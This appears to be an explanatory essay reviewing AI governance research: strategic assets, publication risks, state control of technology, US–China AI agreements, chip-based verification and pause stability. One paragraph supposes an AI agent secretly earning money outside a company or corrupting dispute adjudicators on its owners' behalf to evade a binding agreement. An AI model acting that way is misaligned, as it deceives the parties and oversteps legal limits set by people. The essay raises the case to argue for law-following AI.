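Ding came to think that analysts paid too much attention to who invents new technology. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* argues that a country benefits from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the economy, and that China was poorly placed to do this. The evidence includes China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. MERICS reports that local adoption of language models is high, which counts against this argument, although businesses can adopt a chatbot much faster than they can reorganize a factory around it.

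### What makes an asset strategic

A government that wants to protect its AI industry also has to decide which parts of it need help. Officials often call a technology "strategic" without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. The externality is the part of its costs or benefits that firms and individual military organizations ignore because it falls on others. Nationalization in this formula means the degree to which those effects give one country an advantage over its rivals, not state ownership.

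Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important, but armies can easily buy them, so they don't need a head of government's attention. Basic medical research has large benefits that companies can't fully capture, but those benefits soon spread to rival countries.

Ding and Dafoe describe three reasons why markets may neglect a strategic asset.

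| Logic | Why the state may need to act | Historical example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | High costs and early leads keep newcomers out | Aircraft engines | Platforms that improve as users supply data |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread so widely that no investor can collect them all | Railroads | AI as a general-purpose technology |
| Dependency | A few suppliers could cut off something with no good substitute | Nitrates in the First World War | Advanced chips and the equipment to make them |

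Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, so a British naval blockade could cut Germany off. Oil fits all three logics, but the logics can also conflict, as they did when Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

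The main case study is America's technological rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1986 the US government designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. But many standard tools had several foreign suppliers, so a cutoff was unlikely. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing America's dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on a few products that Japan dominated, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

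Military planners overlooked Avtex, an apparel company and the only producer of a rayon fiber used in missiles and rockets. In November 1988 it announced it was closing because of foreign competition. Certifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so the government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open. A search for dependencies might have identified the rayon, which would not have appeared on a list of impressive technologies.

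The framework gives most weight to infrastructure when applied to AI. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with many complementary innovations, and they think policymakers pay too much attention to dependency. Export controls on chipmaking equipment show the trade-off. American firms had about half the world market, so the government could use the controls to hold back China's military. But the firms would lose revenue, and competitors in Europe and Japan could grow stronger. The controls involve economic and military considerations at once, so Dafoe's condition is better understood as a gradual shift than as a switch from one to the other.

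The formula has no units and works best as a checklist. Ding and Dafoe don't claim that the Japanese case proves their theory. The formula assesses what gives one country an advantage over others, which fits awkwardly with the rest of the agenda. An AI disaster that harmed every country equally would have an enormous externality but no effect on rivalry, so preventing it would score zero. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that such goods may still deserve a government's attention, but their framework provides no way to compare them with strategic ones.

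### When publishing research helps attackers

A government can't keep a strategic technology from its rivals if scientists publish it. Dafoe observed in 2018 that researchers did most basic AI work in the open, because they wanted recognition and believed in scientific openness. He thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or strategically important, and he asked for a comparison of ways to fully or partly close off research or assets such as computing power. He wrote that leaders in a race should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading if close races are more dangerous, but later race models undermined that premise.

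OpenAI provided a test case in February 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI called this "staged release" an experiment in responsible disclosure. The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw privately warn the manufacturer before they tell the public.

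OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to tools like GPT-2 to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, partly to help others detect them.

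Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, question whether the comparison with software flaws is valid. They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could do without it. This depends on whether each side can apply the knowledge and whether it would have acquired that knowledge anyway. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether an effective defense exists, how many people will work on one, and how much it costs to put in place.

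Publication helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", among people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups want to generate fake reviews. Ten could build a text generator unaided, 30 could build one from a detailed paper, 40 could only run a finished model, and the other 20 could use neither. A paper would help 30 groups, while releasing the model would help 70. The Brown students showed that replication was possible for skilled outsiders, which is little evidence about the 40 groups that need a finished model.

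Computer security favors disclosure because a patch can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and reach users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a nuclear bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

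Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles these harder cases, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize one another by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. Software that detects fakes might help, but a company would have to monitor calls and accept false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

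Defenders may also gain less than Socher assumed. On a platform like Facebook, the defender is a large company whose own AI researchers are likely to make the relevant discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science, so a paper that would reduce security might still be worth publishing.

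Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for setting a norm, but it exaggerates what one laboratory can achieve while others keep publishing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after a nine-month delay. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the delay was useful only if somebody used the time to prepare a defense.

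Shevlane continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, about attempts to govern how AI researchers share models and other software. By 2026 the leading companies were withholding much more than model files. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. Dafoe had considered this kind of closed research, and he and Shevlane foresaw that outsiders would struggle to hold a laboratory accountable without some view of its research.

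### How governments have taken control of earlier technologies

States can also restrict research by law. Dafoe asks how likely governments are to securitize AI before transformative capabilities arrive, what legal tools they could use against companies, and how companies and scientists would respond. He also suggests studying past attempts to control other technologies, as Jade Leung did in her doctoral thesis.

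*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) compares American aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography. Leung chose them because, like AI, they had broad economic uses and affected national security. In her model, the state at first pays for much of the research. As the technology matures, companies take over the funding and innovation, so the state increasingly depends on them for technology that its armed forces want. Meanwhile, it tries harder to stop companies and researchers from sharing that technology with foreign rivals.

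All three histories broadly fit this pattern. The government tightened its controls when it perceived a specific threat, and it used a wide range of tools.

| Technology | Source of alarm | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | China's rise as a rival in space | Export controls on satellites |
| Biotechnology | The 2001 anthrax attacks and experiments with dangerous uses | Export controls on research materials, visa restrictions on foreign researchers, limits on funding for risky experiments |
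| Cryptography | Foreign espionage, cyberattacks and the loss of access to communications | Export controls on products, seizure of patents under a secrecy law, review of papers before publication, pressure for weaker encryption standards |

Many of these tools don't require the state to own anything. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, privately pressed researchers to withdraw papers and lobbied covertly for encryption it could break more easily. A government could use similar methods on AI companies long before it considered nationalizing one, and the public might not notice.

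The model was less accurate about resistance. Leung had expected the public to criticize companies for selling to the state, but this happened only in cryptography. She had also expected researchers to clash with companies over ethics, but this happened only in biotechnology, where they argued about patents and openness. Apple and Google, which had public reputations to protect, publicly refused to give the National Security Agency user data, while less visible service providers and infrastructure operators cooperated.

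The state also has a lot of power over companies that depend on government contracts, as aerospace firms do, including newer ones like SpaceX. Biotechnology and cryptography firms get little of their revenue from the government, and the same has been true of most AI companies. This helps explain how Google could afford to let its Project Maven contract lapse. A laboratory that came to rely on defense contracts would be less free to refuse such work.

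Leung developed the model from existing scholarship and intuition, then refined it using the same cases, so their fit with the model is weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be. The cases are also all American and can't show how the Chinese government would treat a Chinese laboratory, over which it has other means of influence. Ding reported in 2018 that the government was already exploring party committees inside large technology companies and special shares that would give it a say in their management.

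Leung predicted that legislation would increasingly constrain AI companies, that the state would press them to serve defense, and that some would sell to it willingly. She also predicted that researchers would lose political influence, despite the employee protests of 2018, and that the state would use export controls to limit AI's spread. Maven continued after Google withdrew, which supports her prediction that some companies would be willing suppliers. Her prediction about export controls has proved the most accurate, since American restrictions on chips became central to the rivalry with China.

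The leading American laboratories are still companies in late 2026, not government projects, so the United States has treated the hardware as a security matter much more than the research itself. Ding and Dafoe's trade-off applies here too, because the export controls give Washington leverage only while China needs foreign chips, and they give China a strong reason to make its own. MERICS reports that Beijing has made domestic capability a top priority in the face of the controls, with Huawei leading the effort alongside Chinese chipmakers.

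## Designing agreements to avoid or end a race

Besides export controls, which one country imposes on another, Dafoe wants to know what rivals could agree to do together. He calls it imperative to study how countries could avoid or end an AI race, because the risks of racing are likely to be large.

### From norms to institutions

Dafoe arranges the possible solutions by how explicit and formal they are. Norms, the least formal, are rough understandings about which actions are unacceptable and how other countries will respond. Nobody has to sign anything, so norms can develop even between hostile governments. But they tend to be crude, are often inadequate and may even discourage the wrong things. They also cover only actions that others can observe, and a government that can detect a rival's nuclear test may not notice a training run in a data center.

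Diplomatic agreements ("soft law") and treaties specify in more detail than norms what counts as compliance and what happens to violators. They can be more effective than norms, but countries have to cooperate more to reach them. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds a permanent staff that can settle ambiguous cases, check compliance, help with later negotiations and sometimes enforce the rules.

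Suppose two countries want people, not AI systems, to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Their leaders could start a norm by saying so in public. A written agreement would have to define what counts as a human decision, including whether an officer makes one by approving a machine's recommendation in ten seconds. A treaty could add penalties, and an institution could send inspectors. Each step makes cheating harder but takes longer to negotiate and may reveal more about how the weapons work.

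According to Dafoe, cooperation often begins with norms, continues with weak treaties between a few countries and ends in institutions. Governments that expect transformative AI within a few years may not have time to go through these steps in order. The later steps may also be difficult for some technologies, and Dafoe suggests that cyber weapons could be an example.

### Six conditions for cooperation

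Dafoe offers six conjectures about when countries are more likely to cooperate over transformative AI. The table gives his 2018 assessment of each, then applies the same conditions to late 2026.

| Condition | Verdict in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Could favor AI, if countries came to see racing as an existential risk | Better, since the American and Chinese leaders now discuss limits |
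| They otherwise trust each other | Favorable, because China and the West had a "relatively cooperative" relationship | Worse |
| They agree on what a deal should contain | Unfavorable | Slightly better: researchers have drafted treaties, but governments have no common text |
| Anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly | Unfavorable, though technology might help | Better in theory, but much of the technology does not exist yet |
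| A country loses little if the other side cheats | Unfavorable, though technology might help | Worse, because AI is advancing faster |
| Countries otherwise have little reason to cheat | Unfavorable | Worse, because AI is worth more to armies and companies |

The assessment of trust is now the most outdated. Dafoe's description of China and the West as "relatively cooperative" was a modest claim, because he was comparing them with the rivals in other arms races, such as the Cold War. But elsewhere in the agenda he mentioned the trade war that the Trump administration had started, and the United States has since added controls on advanced chips.

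Countries can sometimes cooperate without much trust if they are frightened enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe threats can lead even rival powers to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. It adds that governments may still insist on being able to check what the other side does.

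In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

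US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this.

So far the two countries have the beginnings of a norm about something neither can easily observe. An American official can't tell from a Chinese missile launch whether a person or a program chose the target. The incident channel is more immediately useful because each side can use it to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

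### Four kinds of international body

Countries that don't trust each other may prefer to have a third party check or enforce their agreement. Dafoe describes four models, each more powerful than the one before.

| Model | Precedent | What the body does | Problem it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | The safety standards work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Defines what counts as safe | Nobody checks compliance or punishes violations |
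| Verifier | The IAEA and the WTO | Also checks compliance, rules on violations and authorizes states to impose sanctions | States may be unwilling to punish a powerful offender |
| Enforcer | None named | Also has the means to enforce the rules itself | Great powers would have to create something that could overrule them |
| Controller | The Atomic Development Authority, which American experts proposed in 1946 | Controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on it | Whoever captured the body would control the technology too |

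Dafoe thinks the standards agency is almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. With it, each country would know what compliance means and know that the others knew it too. The verifier depends on sanctions, which work best when they have time to take effect. A year of lost exports can lead a country to change a trade policy that breaks the rules, but a country that secretly builds a decisive AI system may already have won by then.

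The stronger models would address this problem but create another, because an organization able to stop the United States or China from building AI would be powerful enough to become a tyranny. Dafoe also mentions two routes that need no neutral body. One side could form a coalition large enough to win or to include everyone, or a single racer could "stabilize" the world alone. The second route would give one country the kind of dominance that makes its rivals race.

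### The attempt to control atomic weapons in 1946

The agenda asks what researchers can learn from the failure to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) took up this question in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a case study of the years 1944 to 1951. They relied mainly on historians' work, which covers American decisions much more than Soviet ones. Because one shock could have changed the outcome of a single case, they put less weight on the failure itself than on how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to new information.

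The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, appeared in March 1946. It argued that inspections would not be enough and proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic facility. The authority would spread the facilities across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs at the end of the process.

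President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. Baruch's plan would have left mining and refining to private industry, imposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators, and abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union replied that countries should destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violations under their own laws. In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions effectively killed it.

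Much of the difficulty lay in the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

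Inspection was also dangerous, because a list of Soviet atomic facilities could be used to choose targets. Several American generals favored attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

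Domestic politics and poor information made agreement harder. Truman chose Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which critics considered irrelevant because countries could respond to a violation whatever the Security Council decided. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and industry to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

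Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations. By mid-1946 both governments were using them mainly for propaganda, and Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. International control might have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two equally strong superpowers.

A plan for international control of nuclear weapons would normally have seemed naive, but it became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from skeptics as well as idealists. The destruction was visible, the war had discredited ordinary politics, and scientists had organized to campaign for control. This is a good reason to draft AI agreements before a crisis, as the agenda recommends, because leaders may be willing to consider one for only a few months.

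Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways the analogy with AI fails. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and already earn money from it. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than software, and the danger of a bomb is easier to understand than the danger of a misaligned system. Perhaps most importantly, a country with enough missiles to retaliate after any attack gains little from having more, so the two sides can settle for rough equality, but AI has no obvious level at which further improvement stops being useful.

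The choice of case is another limitation, because a study of one failure can show what went wrong but not which remedies work. The agenda also suggested studying the arms control efforts that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

### Standards and claims that outsiders can check

Other members of the first cohort studied less ambitious arrangements. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argues that existing organizations could do much of what a new standards agency would do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE were already developing AI standards, and a WTO agreement requires member states to use international standards.

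Cihon distinguishes standards that spread by themselves from those that need enforcement. Manufacturers adopt the Wi-Fi standard because a device that can't connect to others is hard to sell. An environmental standard costs a company money and mostly benefits other people, so somebody has to check compliance and reward it. ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Companies paid partly because certification improved their reputation with regulators.

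Safety standards for basic AI research would be harder to spread because experiments are not sold to customers. Cihon thinks such standards are unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by AI researchers and outside pressure. In 2019, the leading AI laboratories that said they worried about such risks were not on the standards committees.

Standards can also build trust. A laboratory that publicly commits to a safety procedure tells its competitors something about its work without revealing its methods. Cihon notes that modest early agreements have led to stronger ones. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

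A commitment builds little trust if nobody can tell whether the company keeps it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) examines how developers can make verifiable claims, which other people can assess, about whether their systems are safe, secure, fair and protective of privacy. For example, outsiders can check a company's statement that a named laboratory tested a model for two weeks and found three serious faults, but they can do little with a statement that the company takes safety seriously. The report treats verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development, which also depends on laws and their enforcement.

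Even after a claim has been verified, most people may still be unable to check it themselves. METR could check Anthropic's claims against evidence that the public never saw, but a rival company or government had to trust METR's result. Rivals in an international agreement would probably want their own inspector.

### Agreements that survive technical change

An agreement can stop working even if everyone obeys it, because the technology changes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that stays under a fixed limit on computing power will achieve after three years what once took 27 times as much, and the limit would no longer prevent what its drafters feared.

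In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe looks to contract and treaty law for ways to handle uncertainty about the future. The parties may not know which future will occur or even what the possibilities are, and the actual future may be unfamiliar to them. They can't write a rule for every case in advance, so O'Keefe recommends that they agree now to be bound by certain later decisions, within limits set at the start.

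Lawyers have five main tools for this:

- An *option* lets one party accept an offer at a later date.
- *Impossibility doctrines* release parties when circumstances change dramatically.
- *Contractual standards* use flexible terms, such as "best efforts", in place of exact duties.
- *Renegotiation clauses* make parties return to the table under certain conditions.
- *Third-party resolution* gives an expert or arbitrator the power to decide.

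Courts apply the impossibility doctrines narrowly. If a hotel burns down, its owner can stop paying a country club for guest privileges. But a shipping company must still deliver promised cargo if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage lengthens from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, but O'Keefe cites a legal scholar who found that no country had ever used it successfully in court. So a government would be unwise to rely on it to escape an AI treaty that had become dangerous.

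The most promising design for a limit on computing power probably combines a flexible standard with a third party. A treaty could forbid training runs above a stated level of risk and let a technical panel lower the computing limit every six months. But no court could force a great power to obey, so a country that disliked the panel's decision could ignore it.

AI agents might also evade an agreement on their owners' behalf. *Law-Following AI 3* considers a company that has made a binding promise about its future earnings. Its AI agent could secretly earn money outside the company and pass it to the shareholders, or corrupt the people who decide disputes. Agents designed to obey the law would do neither, so parties would have more reason to sign agreements before AGI arrives.

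### Checking an AI agreement

Dafoe hoped in 2018 that technology might make compliance easier to verify. Researchers studied this in detail in 2025 and 2026, mostly by focusing on chips, since chips are easier to count than ideas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of safety tests are genuine. The report uses computing power as a stand-in for danger because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a more direct rule. Agreeing on what counts as compliance is still the agenda's third condition, because countries can't verify compliance until they have done so.

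Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Security features inside the chips could record what they do. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Several imperfect checks can be strong together. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violator would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. In practice they could fail together, for instance if a government picked only loyal staff and also tampered with the equipment.

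The technical methods are meant to solve the problem that the negotiators could not solve in 1946, by confirming that a country is keeping its promises without exposing its models, data or code. But Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

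These methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements and divide the work into controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two tasks are feasible. Inspectors can cut the power to a known building, and very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets less attention in the proposals.

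Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it searched only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

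Detecting violations gets harder as algorithms improve. If a violation takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples each year, the same violation would take about 11,000 chips in two years, which a satellite could still detect, but only about 3,700 in three.

One response is to restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict this research and limit large training runs. It proposes non-invasive checks on researchers and suggests that monitoring is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance, but leaves open which research they should prohibit.

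Counting skilled people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Inspectors would then have to watch the chips that run those systems, which brings back the problem of hidden facilities. Research restrictions could also affect safety work, since a method for understanding a model may help its developers improve it.

### How long a pause could last

The agenda's fifth condition depends partly on *breakout time*, the time a country that cheats needs to gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how breakout time changes while two countries pause AI development. The leader stops when the follower is six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. That help fades as the gap narrows, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the stopped leader.

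The pause freezes capability, but both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. After two years of pause, the follower could secretly catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, so the leader would have less time to discover the violation and respond.

This makes monitoring more expensive. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72% chance of finding it within 12 months, but only a 47% chance within six. To have a 72% chance within six months, they would have to raise the monthly chance to 19%.

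In Gan's model, countries are willing to keep the agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. The table shows how long this condition holds under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
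| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, envisages a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these changes alone would make an agreement last. The exact figures depend on assumed costs and benefits that nobody has measured, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the dates. Limiting chip production could also make an agreement last longer, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would do this.

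In the model, if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American export controls on chips may therefore make a pause easier to maintain by keeping China's computing power lower, but they may also damage the trust that would help the two countries agree to one.

### When companies want to slow down together

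Companies could in principle agree to slow down without waiting for a treaty, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Dafoe's section on avoiding races does not mention this obstacle. For companies, moving up his ladder from a vague norm to a detailed written commitment with penalties makes an agreement more effective, but also makes it look more like a cartel.

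On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

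The subscribers' theory seems weak if the leaders only expressed similar opinions, since competitors can reach the same view independently. It would be stronger if the leaders had privately promised one another to delay particular models. The risk of a lawsuit may still discourage companies from discussing useful subjects, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities.

Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which test results and warnings companies may share. It would help less with a joint promise to delay products, so companies that want to pause together probably need a government to require the pause.

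## Designing ideal values and institutions

Dafoe's third cluster, ideal governance, is about what governments and companies should do with the time a pause in AI development would give them. He starts by defending this work, because it can look premature while the great powers have no shared draft of a treaty.

### Why study ideals during a rivalry

Dafoe argues that people can steer events better if they know what they are trying to achieve, and that rivals cooperate more easily when they can see an outcome they would all accept. A government might want to stop racing but refuse to sign anything because it doesn't know who will run the resulting institution. A plan that sets out who decides what, and by which voting rules, would answer that worry. If the plan were attractive and stable enough, he writes, the remaining problem would be the order of the steps. This is harder than he makes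 it sound, since much of the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946 was about the order of the steps.

Dafoe also thinks that today's governance problems resemble later ones. A company's board and a future international AI coalition both need to commit to some common good, and both have to assure the people they represent that their leaders are keeping that commitment. The coalition would represent more people and face higher stakes. Companies can therefore try out arrangements that the world may need later, when mistakes would do much more harm.

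Some commitments are also easier to make early. Dafoe's example is a commitment to share future wealth. He argues that this is easier to make early because people care less about distant costs than immediate ones, an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and nobody knows yet who will have the money.

Suppose that one of two countries will gain 100 units of wealth from AI, that each has an even chance, and that a country's benefit is the square root of the wealth it receives. Without a deal, each expects a benefit of 5, the average of 10 and 0. If they agree in advance to split the wealth equally, each is certain of 50 units and a benefit of about 7.1, so both should sign. Once they know who has won, sharing would reduce the winner's benefit from 10 to about 7.1.

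### Finding values that people share

The cluster's first task is to find values and principles that different groups can coordinate around. Dafoe asks what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, companies and governments want from AI, and how to mediate when they want different things. The first cohort's surveys covered Americans and machine learning researchers, a small fraction of the people whose views Dafoe asks about.

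People agree most easily on principles that are too general to settle specific questions. Leading AI researchers endorsed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which call for sharing AI's economic benefits broadly but don't specify how much a company should give or to whom. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives the example of privacy. Almost everyone wants AI to respect it, but most people would presumably give up some for life-saving medical treatments, and cultures will differ over how much. The paper concludes that, besides principles, people need decision-making processes that all sides will accept as legitimate. Much of the task of defining ideal values therefore becomes part of designing institutions.

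Values also change. Dafoe asks whether there are principles that would "learn with us" and keep people from making large mistakes in the meantime. A simple example would be a rule that expires after ten years unless members renew it. As a starting point, he offers the policy goals that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose for a world with superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020).

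He picks out two of these goals that seem crucial but conflict. One is *security*, which includes AI safety and the ability to stabilize the world against new dangers. The other is *autonomy*, which covers freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. For example, a country that refuses to let inspectors into its data centers is exercising its autonomy, but it may also be hiding a project that endangers everyone else.

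Dafoe writes that security may require centralized control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects along with the ability to shut them down quickly. A world of several cooperating powers might need neither, so he asks researchers to look for the arrangements that infringe least on freedom.

### The case for much stronger control

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most forceful argument for security. GovAI listed the manuscript among its 2018 research, and a journal published it in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

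Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the method would leak, and a few people would use it.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

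- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Changing the third feature would do little to reduce the risk. Suppose that 100,000 people would use a black ball, and that the number of attacks needed for devastation could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Devastation is then certain, because there are always enough attackers. Persuading half of them to give up would lower the probability only to 94%, because there is only a 6% chance that devastation takes more than 50,000 attacks. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the number of attackers would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

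That leaves the first two features. To stop individuals, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if a tag cost about $140 a year. To stop states from using a black ball against one another, the world would need a global authority able to overrule them. He includes AI among the technologies that might give states a strong reason to strike first, a risk that domestic surveillance would do little to reduce.

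Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also declines to judge whether surveillance and global government would be desirable overall. Critics sometimes miss these limits. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about the argument, one commenter objected that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only in particular cases, such as a biological weapon that would let one person kill billions.

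AI is not currently such a case. Dafoe was writing about surveillance of AI projects, and the largest projects need huge data centers, so inspectors can monitor buildings instead of people. Bostrom's argument would apply much more strongly if people could build catastrophic systems on ordinary computers. More efficient algorithms reduce the amount of hardware a dangerous system needs, and that amount largely determines how much freedom people would have to give up for security.

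### Guarding the guards

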